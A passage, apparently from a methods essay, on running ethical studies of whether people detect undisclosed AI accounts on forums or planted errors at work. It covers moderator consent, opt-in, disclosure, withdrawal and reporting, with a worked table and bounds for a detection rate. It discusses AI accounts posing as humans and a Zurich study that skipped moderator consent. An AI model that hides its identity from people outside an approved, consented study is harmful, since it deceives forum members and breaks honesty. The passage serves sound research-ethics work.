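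On an existing forum, researchers also need the moderators' agreement, which the Zurich team never sought. Moderators can rule out sensitive topics, stop the study if it causes harm, and give the researchers access to private flags and removed comments. One moderator could be the researchers' contact while the others handle flags as usual, without knowing which accounts are AIs. Moderators can't consent for members, but they could announce that approved studies may use undisclosed AI accounts during the coming year, and let members opt in. Members who opt in may mind AIs less than those who don't, and so may be less likely to report one.

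At the end, the researchers should tell everyone which accounts were AIs and let people withdraw their data. They should publish how many withdraw, because people who feel foolish about being deceived may be the most likely to do it, which would make the noticing rate look too high. Disclosure makes a forum's members more suspicious, so a second study there would start from a different level of false suspicion.

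Staff also need to know that nobody will punish them for missing a planted error. CREST's *phishing your staff* warns that simulated phishing can cause mistrust and resentment, and that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting real incidents. An employer that disciplines engineers for missing planted errors could therefore lower the reporting rate it is trying to measure.

### What a study should report

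At a minimum, a study should publish four things, shown here for the groups with the discouraging rule:

| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Rules in force | No public accusations of bad faith or false identity; two removed comments cost $5 |
| Channels observed | Public comments, including removed ones; private flags; a confidential questionnaire before disclosure |
| False suspicion rate | 18% in the questionnaire, 0.5% in reports |
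| Range of d consistent with the data | 8% to 33% |

A study with planted cases at work should add how often it planted them, and how often real ones occur if anyone knows.

The lower bound for d is 8.3%, which is the 12 points of excess suspicion minus a margin of 3.7 points. The upper bound is 32.8%, which is the 30% who suspected the AI plus a margin of 2.8 points. The upper bound assumes that everyone who suspected the AI had really noticed it, and that everyone who noticed it said so in the questionnaire. If only 80% of those who noticed said so, d could be as high as 41%. Based on the reports alone, d could have been anywhere between 0.5% and 100%.
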